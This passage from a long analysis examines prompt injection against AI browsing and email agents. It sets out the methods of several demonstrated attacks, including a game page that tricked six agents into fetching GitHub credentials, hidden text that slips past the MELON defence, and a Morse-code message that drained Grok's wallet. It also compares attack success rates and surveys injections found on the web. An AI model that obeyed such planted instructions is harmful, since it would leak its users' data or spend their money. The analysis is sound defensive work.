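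Real attempts aren't independent, which helps both attackers and defenders. An agent that ignores a message once will often ignore it again, and a mail provider that sees hundreds of hostile messages from one sender can block that sender. But an attacker can subscribe to the same product, try messages on his own account until one works reliably, and send his victim only that one. An attack success rate is an average over the attacks a tester happened to choose, so it can understate how often a real attacker's chosen message works.

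Card companies accept some fraud because they can limit each loss and refund the customer. A company could treat an agent's unwanted purchases the same way, but leaked data is harder to remedy. In TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*, Chris Anderson, who runs the AI company ByteNova, said of financial portals and patient records, "Once it's out, it's out." So a failure rate that might be tolerable for an agent that orders groceries could be far too high for one that reads a doctor's mail.

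### The same weakness in product after product

Prompt injection has worked against agents from several companies, so careless engineering at one of them is unlikely to be the explanation. In August 2025 Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of Brave published an injection attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. Roesner and Kohlbrenner list it among several early attacks that fooled agentic browsers. Brave stood to gain from Perplexity's embarrassment, since it makes a competing browser with its own AI assistant.

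Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* mentions two more reports from that autumn. In October the security firm SquareX identified potential weaknesses in the architecture of Comet and Atlas, including prompt injection and malicious downloads. In November another firm, Cato Networks, described an attack it called HashJack, which puts hostile instructions in the web address of a genuine site, so checking that the site is real would not expose the attack.

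The widest of these demonstrations came in June 2026 from LayerX, which sells browser protection. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX built a web page with a game that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent had accepted that the usual rules didn't apply in the game, the page sent it to the user's logged-in GitHub account to fetch login credentials, and the agent handed them over as if doing so were part of the game. LayerX used a harmless file in place of real credentials. The attack worked on all six products LayerX tried, and none of the agents flagged the theft as a breach of its rules. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* lists the products as Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension.

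LayerX sells a remedy, so it had reason to choose a striking demonstration, and one success against each product is weak evidence of how often the attack works. ThaiCERT repeated LayerX's account without testing the attack itself. OpenAI's response gives the finding some support, though, because LayerX says OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. LayerX also says Anthropic attempted a fix that failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies didn't reply.

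The range of products that failed matters more than any single failure. These products come from different companies and have different designs, so better engineering at one company is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Gartner's advice to employers

In December 2025, Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on technology, published a report called *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. In it, Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote that heads of security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, they defined an AI browser as one with a sidebar that can summarise or discuss the page and an agent that can carry out tasks on websites, including sites that require a login.

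Prompt injection was only one of the Gartner analysts' reasons. The sidebar sends what the user is looking at to the AI company's servers, and the default settings favour convenience over security. An agent may misunderstand its task and book the wrong flight, or hand an employee's password to a phishing site. Staff might also get an agent to complete their compulsory security training for them. The analysts expected it to take "years, not months" just to understand the risks, and thought organisations with a low tolerance for risk might have to keep their blocks in place for longer.

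Solving prompt injection would not be enough to change Gartner's advice, because an employer that objects to confidential pages being sent outside the company would still object if the agent could not be hijacked. Many individual users will care less about this, but Gartner wrote its advice for organisations that manage other people's browsers.

The advice was also less absolute than its headline. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, written early in 2026, Xu recommended blocking the browsers "for now" and piloting them later, once they are more secure. For organisations that still wanted to run a pilot, he advised reviewing the security of the service behind the browser, turning off data retention, and choosing employees who understand AI well. Those employees should use the agent only for low-risk tasks, watch it closely and stop it if it behaves oddly. He also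 advised organisations to decide deliberately whether to let such tools connect to their email at all.

Rob T Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, explains in ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business* that an attacker who hijacks an agent with access to Gmail can extract messages and create forwarding rules. A forwarding rule would keep copying mail to the attacker after the agent had finished its task. Lee accepts that the productivity gains are real, but doubts whether firms' security is ready for an agent with so much access.

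Parts of Gartner's exception are hard to apply. Will Tran of the security firm Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that AI companies won't let customers inspect a model's inner workings or training data, so a review of the service can't go very deep. Xu also suggested experimenting with suppliers that the organisation already trusts, and gave Microsoft Edge as an example. But Thurrott points out that Edge counts as an AI browser by Gartner's definition. An organisation that trusts Microsoft with its documents has reason to worry less about where its data goes, but that trust is not evidence that Edge's agent is harder to fool.

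Gartner has since taken a more permissive line on AI agents in general. InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) reported in May that Gartner expects a large company to go from about 15 agents in 2025 to as many as 150,000 by 2028, and that it no longer regards blocking or tightly restricting them as a long-term solution. ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* describes Gartner's proposal to base controls on how much an agent can do. Controls would be light for an agent that only reads, tighter for one that drafts email for a person to send, tighter still for one that sends after approval, and strictest for one that acts alone. Neither statement is specifically about AI browsers, and both are compatible with blocking them temporarily.

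### Would a ban work?

The most common reply to Gartner is that employees will use agents anyway. Javvad Malik of the training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last, and recommended assessing the AI services behind each browser. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* is harsher, arguing that people under pressure to be productive always find workarounds, and that a ban on Comet achieves little when Microsoft, Slack and Google have already put agents into ordinary office software. It recommends buying specialised AI security tools and names several. According to InfoCom, Gartner itself now warns that employees who can't use approved agents may turn to unapproved ones that their managers can't see.

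Employers can reasonably worry that if they ban agents, employees will use them secretly. An approved agent that keeps logs may well be safer than a secret one on a personal laptop. But this is a poor defence of the companies that release agents, because employees can only bring in a product that somebody has already put on sale. Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence Security, told TechNewsWorld that people try new tools at home first and then bring the habit to work. If he is right, releasing agents to consumers makes it harder for employers to refuse them.

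Security Boulevard argues more convincingly that the danger comes from the agent, not the browser around it. Someone who blocks Atlas but connects an email agent to the company mailbox has hardly reduced the risk. But that is a reason to extend Gartner's caution to email agents as well.

Defenders of release can also point out that these attacks were demonstrations, and that none of the research identifies a victim. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used their own accounts, Wang and colleagues used invented data, and LayerX stole a harmless file. The research shows that certain attacks are possible and, in SOPBench's case, how often they succeed once an agent encounters them, but it can't show how often agents encounter them in ordinary use.

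That reply would have more force if Kohlbrenner had predicted that most users of browsing agents would lose their savings. He only advised them not to trust these systems to protect their information, and a working theft on a test page is good evidence for that advice.

### "Not yet" and "not with this design"

The companies also reply that defences have improved since the critics wrote, which answers some objections better than others.

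Gartner advises against the agents for now. It wants proof of robust safeguards and then a pilot, which better products could in principle satisfy. Kohlbrenner's remark that agents may be good enough in time suggests a similar view. Critics like these should change their advice if test results become good enough.

In 2025, Willison objected to the design of these agents. He thinks that if an agent reads strangers' text, has the user's logins and can send data out, making the model harder to fool will never make the agent safe enough. A fall in the attack success rate from 11.2% to 1% or less therefore gives him little reason to change his mind. He would need a different kind of product, designed so that a fooled model couldn't do much damage.

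In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner are closer to Willison's position than Kohlbrenner's public remark suggests. They expect models to keep improving, but argue that a model can't offer the guarantees that a browser's architecture can. They also don't expect warnings and permission prompts to make up for this. They call for architectural changes, such as running a separate agent for each site, tracking where each piece of information came from, and reserving some sensitive actions for the human user. By "not yet", they seem to mean not until someone has redesigned the product.

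Wang and colleagues have built a version of one of these ideas, called SOPGuard. It labels each piece of data with the site it came from and keeps the label when the agent summarises or rewrites the data. If the agent is about to write the data into a different site, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. In BrowserOS, it reduced violations on SOPBench to zero with no significant loss in the agent's ability to complete tasks, and it slowed the agent by about 2% to 6%.

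This is the best evidence here that a safer design can still be useful. However, SOPGuard's inventors ran the test themselves, on their own benchmark and in one open-source browser. SOPGuard also lets users decide whether to move data between sites, since they often want to, so its protection depends on their judgment.

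## How often do attacks succeed in tests?

Good enough test results should persuade critics whose only objection to browsing agents is that they aren't ready yet. Published attack success rates run from zero to well over half, sometimes for the same model, because testers differ in the attacks they choose, the number of tries they allow and how they count successes. Anthropic publishes more of these rates than its competitors, so Claude has the longest published record.

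### Anthropic's record

In the August 2025 test described in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Willison called the lower rate catastrophic. The test had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one case, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer told Claude to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and the unprotected agent deleted them. Anthropic didn't state whether it was counting cases or attempts. No whole number of cases out of 123 gives 11.2%, so Anthropic probably ran cases more than once and counted attempts.

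In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attempts the model encountered, 8.0% succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% succeeded with Anthropic's newest safeguards. The safeguards from the August launch had halved the success rate in August, but against this attacker they lowered it only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

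The November safeguards also did much worse in a later test. By 2026, newer models had reached 0% on the old test even without safeguards, so Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. When the extension became generally available, Anthropic reported that these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the November safeguards. The safeguards therefore prevented about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, down from more than four-fifths in the old test.

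The two tests also differ in other ways. In the November test, Opus 4.5 ran without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, and Anthropic has since replaced the model that graded the results. But these changes affect the rates with and without safeguards alike, so they probably don't explain why the safeguards stopped helping.

According to the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models, the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic then tried the attacks on other models, with ten attempts per environment. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking and no safeguards, and that at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the environments. With safeguards, the figures were 0.5% and 3.9%.

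Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that 3.7% of attempts succeeded against the model without safeguards, with successes in 11 of the 129 environments. None succeeded with auto mode, which scans incoming text and checks outgoing actions. In the general-availability results for recent models, the only attacks that succeeded despite safeguards were against Fable 5, at a rate of 0.3%, and Anthropic judged them all to be of low severity.

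| Published | Model | Attacks | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot of the Chrome extension | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% (62.8% of environments) | 0.5% (3.9%) |
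| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 3.7% (8.5%) | 0% (0%) |
| General availability, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Red-teamers' attacks | 17.6% | 16.7%, using November 2025 safeguards |

The figures outside brackets are per attempt, or probably so in the case of August 2025.

Anthropic changed the attacks between tests, so this table doesn't show a steady fall from 23.6% to zero, and the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% without safeguards doesn't mean Claude got worse. The rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without safeguards are comparable, since both cards give the same figures for Opus 4.8 in that condition, but the safeguarded rates in the two cards are not. Opus 4.8's safeguarded rate fell from 0.5% in May to 0.08% in July, presumably because Anthropic tested it with auto mode the second time. That 0.08% is one success in 1,290 attempts, and is probably the source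 of the "less than 0.08%" that Anthropic quotes to users in its help article.

Newer models aren't always harder to fool. Without safeguards, 5.9% of attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview and 29.7% against the later Mythos 5. Auto mode also brought Mythos 5's rate down to zero. VentureBeat points out that a business building its own agent on Anthropic's programming interface gets the model without the product safeguards, so it can't assume its agent will match the product's rates.

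### What OpenAI and Google publish

VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in June 2026 and found that no two companies measured the same thing. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published one score, 0.963, for resisting known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. An earlier model, GPT-5.4-thinking, had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat found no rate for browsing or for an attacker who keeps trying.

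The missing browser rate matters because a good score on connectors evidently doesn't mean an agent will resist attacks in the browser. When Wang and colleagues tested Atlas with GPT-5.5, simple injections made it leak data between sites in 99 of 150 runs.

VentureBeat found no figure for Gemini 3's resistance to prompt injection, only a claim that it had increased. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* (November 2026) describes how the company tests Chrome's agent on a synthetic web of thousands of simulated sites. The agent can click, buy and post there without affecting anyone, and every test starts from the same state.

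The hard part is making the synthetic web convincing, since a model may behave differently if it detects a test. An address containing "fake-sandbox" might well reveal one. Google therefore lets the agent visit real addresses, such as YouTube's, while a program between the browser and the internet intercepts each request and returns an imitation. Chrome normally blocks this kind of interception as an attack, so Google makes the test browser trust a custom certificate authority, which certifies each imitation. Other AI agents build the sites. One writes the specification, another writes the code, and several click through the result and report faults until the site works.

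Because Google runs the servers, its engineers can plant an injection at any step of a task and in any part of a page, including visible text, images and the labels that describe buttons to screen readers. This allows them to test a much wider range of attacks than a list of hostile emails would. But to judge the risk of using Chrome's agent, an outsider would need to know how many attacks Google tried, how hard the attackers worked on them and how many succeeded.

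Google's worry about suspicious models could also apply to Anthropic's results. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 consistently rated records of real use as more realistic than records of most of its evaluations. These evaluations were not specifically injection tests. When researchers artificially reduced the model's awareness of being tested, its behaviour changed only moderately. Still, some of a model's resistance in a test may come from recognising the test.

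Anthropic's rates may have faults, but critics can at least check them. VentureBeat calls the 31.5% figure "the one solid piece of ground" in its comparison, and it would be perverse if customers concluded from it that Claude is the riskiest product.

### Outside tests of 2026 models

The widest comparison of recent models uses a benchmark based on attacks from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan built it with the British and American governments' AI institutes, Anthropic and other developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. The attacks are designed to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money, while they write code, use office tools or operate a desktop.

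Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. It was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The other two GPT-5.6 models did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. The comparison favors Anthropic, which published it, but Anthropic tested Claude without safeguards and its rivals' models as sold, with whatever protection they have. A more serious limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody was rewriting them to get past Opus 5.

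People attacked the models live in a one-week contest before the release of Opus 4.8. Gray Swan hid the models' names and offered prizes for successful injections in 12 scenarios, four of them in a browser. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did better than comparable models from other companies, though worse than its own Opus 4.7. Claude again ran without safeguards, so the contest didn't test the protected product that customers use. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up a contest for that model.

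PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested. Its scenarios are long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells AI security, so it has an interest in alarming results. But if the claim is right, every other known benchmark that tested Carbon recorded no successful attacks even though a working attack existed.

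### How adaptive attackers broke 12 defences

Researchers usually test a new defence on attacks that existed before it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences against attackers who had studied them first. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Ten mainly target prompt injection, and two mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model misbehave.

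In each round of an automated attack, the attacker proposed several texts, scored how close each came to hijacking the model, and used the best to write the next batch. In one version, a language model reworded the most promising texts. In another, the team used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model on its successes. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

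Spotlighting, Microsoft's way of marking untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks. So did Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on that request. The adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time, and it raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, from 2% to 96%. Three of four classifiers that scan for injections, including Google's Model Armor and Meta's PromptGuard, failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

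According to VentureBeat, PromptGuard is also one of two defences that Meta used to cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks. The result gives little idea of how well the two defences would work against attackers who had studied them.

The successful attacks exploited how each defence works. Prompt Sandwiching keeps the model focused on the user's request, so one attack used a made-up access policy that required the agent to invite a stranger to the company's Slack workspace before it could carry out that request.

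A defence called MELON runs every task twice. On the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent still tries to take the same actions, the instructions must have come from the material, and MELON raises an alarm. Without information about how MELON works, the search found attacks that evaded it 76% of the time. With that information, the search added a line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions. The agent then didn't repeat the actions on the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

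People did even better than the programs. On a subset of scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared them, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded on every scenario.

The results don't mean that 95% of attacks on a real product would succeed. The team assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and in the tests of classifiers the attacker could see the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A criminal attacking somebody's mailbox would usually know less. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so their percentages can't be used to rank them. None of the 12 defences was a fixed rule about which actions an agent may take, such as a block on all outgoing mail.

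The paper does show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of safety. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already reported a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where they bypassed each of eight defences more than half the time.

### Have newer defences faced the same test?

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers in Canada, China and Sweden examined the common practice of attacking an agent automatically and retraining it on the attacks that work. They used two attack programs against the same small model; one found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection fell for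 attacks in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

The test used only forty tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They think an attack program tends to find one trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, and then reword it thousands of times. An agent retrained on the results learns to resist that trick and not much else. OpenAI's attack-and-retrain loop could have the same weakness unless its attacker keeps finding new kinds of attack. The number of attacks a company has found is therefore a poor measure of how well it has tested its agent.

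The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack program for using a technique it hasn't used before, and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained this way. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to four of the 40 tasks (10%). PIPETTE did far better than the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, even though the researchers had chosen tasks on which the unprotected model was known to fail. But four tasks in 40 is still a lot if one of them is sending money, and the researchers tested only three models, at least one of them small.

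A defence can also reach a low attack success rate by preventing the agent from doing its job. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent finished the user's task only 16% of the time because PromptGuard threw away the whole document along with the attack. Without an attack, the agent trained with PIPETTE finished slightly more tasks than the original model. Anthropic's browser results for Opus 5 would be easier to judge if they included the task completion rate for auto mode.

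Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in its system cards, and its tests are more demanding than most. But the red-teamers adapted their browser attacks to Opus 4.7, and the July card doesn't report a further round adapted to Opus 5 with auto mode on. The result is impressive, but it shows only that auto mode stops strong attacks written for another model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was therefore premature.

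### What the rates imply over many attempts

*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports that Gray Swan's strongest attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate for one attempt. That formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates are lower because some situations are easy to exploit and others are hard to exploit however often the attacker tries.

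The same clustering appears in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards. Attacks succeeded in 3.7% of 1,290 attempts, or about 48 times, and all the successes were in 11 of the 129 environments. Attacks in those 11 worked roughly four times in ten. An attacker who can find out which situations are vulnerable would therefore succeed much more often than the average suggests.

Because successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios, a safeguard can lower the success rate per attempt but do little against an attacker who keeps trying. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 operating a desktop computer with extended thinking, safeguards cut that rate from 7.1% to 5.1%. But when the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, it succeeded at least once in seven scenarios without safeguards and eight with them.

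Even if no attack succeeds in 129 environments, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing no success in 129 independent trials is (1 − 0.023)¹²⁹, or about 5%. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but ten attempts in the same environment provide much less information than attempts in ten different ones.

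Even the 2.3% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. The calculation treats the 129 environments as a random sample of the attacks users will meet, but red-teamers devised them before attackers had seen the finished product. Safeguards that did well against one set of attacks have already twice done little against the next. A new attack technique could push the true rate far above 2.3%, and a quick fix could bring it down again, so no single value of p holds for long.

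The arithmetic can also make the danger look worse than it is, because n is the number of attacks an agent meets, and most pages contain none. Suppose a user's agent reads 50 pages a day and one page in a million carries an injection, a rate invented for illustration. The agent would meet an injection about every 55 years, and even a 10% success rate would hardly matter to that user. With ten million such users, agents would meet 500 injections a day, and a 1% success rate would mean about five hijackings daily.

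Harmless pages don't protect someone an attacker has targeted. Anyone can send a hundred emails to one address, and an agent that reads the whole inbox will read them all. The attacker therefore controls n, the number of injection attempts the agent encounters, at least until a spam filter starts blocking the emails. For everyone else, n depends on how many people are planting injections and where, which no test of a model can measure.

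## What attacks have been seen outside tests?

Several security teams have searched the public web for planted injections and found thousands of pages carrying text aimed at AI systems. Most of it was junk commands, advertising and attempts to keep AI away. There is little evidence that any of it has hurt anyone.

### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026 Google published results from a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. Most are static pages such as blogs and forums, including their comments. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, so the search missed most social media. It also couldn't cover email.

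Searching for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" mostly turns up articles about prompt injection, so Google filtered the pages in three steps. A program picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it looked out of place on the page. People then checked the results. Google acknowledges that this method can miss injections with unusual wording.

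Many of the injections were pranks, such as invisible text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners asked for extra context in AI summaries of their pages, which Google considers benign. Businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors, in one case with an elaborate prompt that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Other site owners tried to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

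Google classed two kinds of injection as malicious. A small number tried to steal data, though Google's example was an experiment by a site's author. Others told the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Researchers published data-theft prompts in 2025 that anyone could copy, but Google found no significant number of attacks as advanced as these.

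Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't say how many there were at the start, so the rise could be a handful of pages or a great many. It also reports no hijacked agents or victims. AI News (2026) nevertheless covered the study with the claim that web pages are "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents".

### How common are planted injections?

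*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Searches of two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

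Only 13 of these were attempts to extract information. Nine targeted the system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model), and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 were attempts to make the AI run a harmful command, such as one to delete a database. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers.

Even eight pages in a million probably overstates how often a browsing agent would meet an injection. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, a part of a website's reply that browsers don't display, so an agent working from screenshots would never see them. Injections were also rarer on the most popular sites. The team found some of the affected pages in an archive from a year earlier, before OpenAI launched Atlas, and about two-thirds of those already had an injection. The people who wrote those injections were mostly worried about programs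 that copy websites.

Site operators had planted about four-fifths of the injections found on Common Crawl pages. Only 220 were in comments and other user-generated content. These are harder for a cautious person to avoid, because a stranger's comment can appear on a site that the person has good reason to trust.

Khodayari and colleagues also tried 100 of the injections on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page in four different formats. The closed commercial models followed the injected instructions in 5 of 800 trials, and the small open models in 50 of 1,200. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show what a browsing agent would have done. It suggests that the injections now on the web are mostly too crude to work on a good model, even without extra safeguards.

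### Planted text with a motive

Other researchers have looked for attackers who would profit if an agent followed their injected instructions. The clearest examples come from *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks.

One scam page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammers hid text in the page to tell any AI system reviewing advertisements that a compliance team had already approved the ad. They repeated the message in 24 ways, including invisible type, encoded text and several foreign languages, presumably hoping at least one would get past the filters.

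Other pages were aimed more directly at money. One contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another to make a donation, and a third to sign the user up for a paid plan. A fourth contained an order to buy running shoes and a warning that any delay would mean failing a test. That warning may have been part of the trick, or the page may have been somebody's experiment.

Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against prompt injection, writes that the technique is "being actively weaponized", but knows of no confirmed case in which injected text fooled a working ad checker. It ranks attacks by what the attackers wanted because it has little information about which ones succeed.

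Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from another security vendor, describes similar attacks, including attempts to commit financial fraud and to steal API keys, the codes that give software access to paid services. Gurucul's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes something closer to organised crime, in which attackers set up sites imitating payment services and cryptocurrency platforms, manipulated search results to attract visitors, and hid instructions for agents in the pages. Gurucul says this increases the risk of fraudulent transactions, which doesn't establish that any took place.

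Ordinary companies have tried prompt injection too. In February 2026 Microsoft reported more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens an AI assistant with a prompt to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If this works, the user may get slanted advice for months without finding out why.

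### A confirmed theft

In early May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value at $150,000 to $200,000.

Bankr, a trading service, had automatically created Grok's wallet, and its bot took orders from Grok's account on the social network X. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked the tools for making transfers. He then sent Grok a message in Morse code on X, and the two systems transferred 3 billion tokens to him, with Grok acting as a confused deputy.

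Bankr's founder said that about 80% of the funds came back and the rest was in dispute. The AI Incident Database also lists the theft, citing several news reports of the same event.

Grok was acting here as a chatbot on a social network, and the attacker wrote to it openly. The case shows that injection can cost someone money, but it is weak evidence of how often browsing and email agents cause losses. Google, Unit 42, and Khodayari and colleagues identify no victim of an attack on such an agent, but they were looking for planted text, so their data would not have included someone whose mail an attacker had stolen.

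### Sorting the record

Reports of attacks "in the wild" often mix cases that prove very different things. In the table below, planted text counts as an attempted attack only if its author stood to gain from an agent obeying it, at the expense of the agent's user or operator. Text that would only annoy, deter or destroy is listed simply as planted text, however harmful the command.

| Class | Cases |
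|---|---|
| Researchers' demonstrations | Attacks on AI browsers by Zenity, LayerX, Trail of Bits and others |
| Planted text with no known victim | Google's pranks, requests for context, deterrents, deletion commands and data-theft experiment; Unit 42's two destructive commands and two demands for useless output; Forcepoint's destructive and disruptive prompts; most injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted |
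| Attempted attacks | Self-promotion found by Google; Unit 42's scam advertisement, four payment or purchase demands, fake betting site, request for company contacts, job application and spa reviews; Forcepoint's fraud and key-theft prompts; Gurucul's fake payment sites; Microsoft's 31 companies; the self-promotion and 13 data-theft prompts that Khodayari and colleagues counted |
| Confirmed harm | The theft from Grok's wallet |

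Researchers have demonstrated much more capable attacks than those seen outside tests. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Zenity made Anthropic's extension send phishing emails and had Comet steal every password in a user's password manager. As far as researchers can see, real attackers have so far mostly left cruder text on public pages.

### What do few known victims prove?

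A defender of release could argue that these agents have been on sale for a while and working attacks are public, so if the danger were as great as critics claim, we would have heard from victims by now.

How good this argument is depends on how likely a hijacking is to become public. Call that chance q. If H hijackings have happened, and each becomes public independently of the others, the chance that nobody has heard of any is

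(1 − q)ᴴ

Even if no hijackings had become public, the true number could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3 divided by the chance that any one hijacking becomes public. That upper limit would be about 30 if one hijacking in ten became public, and about 3,000 if only one in a thousand did.

Thefts of money would probably be reported fairly often, since people notice missing money and complain to their bank. The lack of public reports is therefore decent evidence that criminals aren't draining thousands of bank accounts through browsing agents. Thefts of mail may almost never be reported, because a message that the agent forwards to a thief looks like one the user sent. Few home users have a log that would show otherwise, and those who spot the forwarded message may blame an ordinary mistake by the agent. A company that discovers the hijacking may have no duty to disclose it publicly.

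The theft from Grok's wallet fits this pattern. Anybody could piece together what had happened, because the attacker wrote to Grok on a public social network and the tokens moved on a public blockchain. Someone who copied a lawyer's inbox would leave no such public record.

Searches of the web can't fill this gap. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a hostile site could show its injection only to particular AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Their search also missed injections in images, in unfamiliar wording and in most languages other than English. They describe their count as a lower bound.

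Harm may really be rare. That supports release if the companies' defences are stopping serious attacks. But if attackers haven't bothered yet, because few people use agents or because other crimes pay better, harm could become more common as agents become popular.

Google leans towards the second explanation. It writes that attackers weigh the resources an attack requires against its benefits, and that injection used to be difficult and often failed to make a hijacked system follow the attacker's instructions reliably. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated soon, as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. The security firm Guardio has already shown how automation could help attackers. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026), Guardio used the agent's running commentary to rewrite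 a scam page until the scam worked on Comet, in less than four minutes.

The public record also suggests that defences are not the main reason for the lack of victims. If they were, we would expect to find many serious attacks that had failed, because an injection stays on its page whether or not it works. Google found few serious attacks of any kind. This is only moderate evidence, because a capable attacker would probably use email, where Google wasn't looking.

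### What would settle it?

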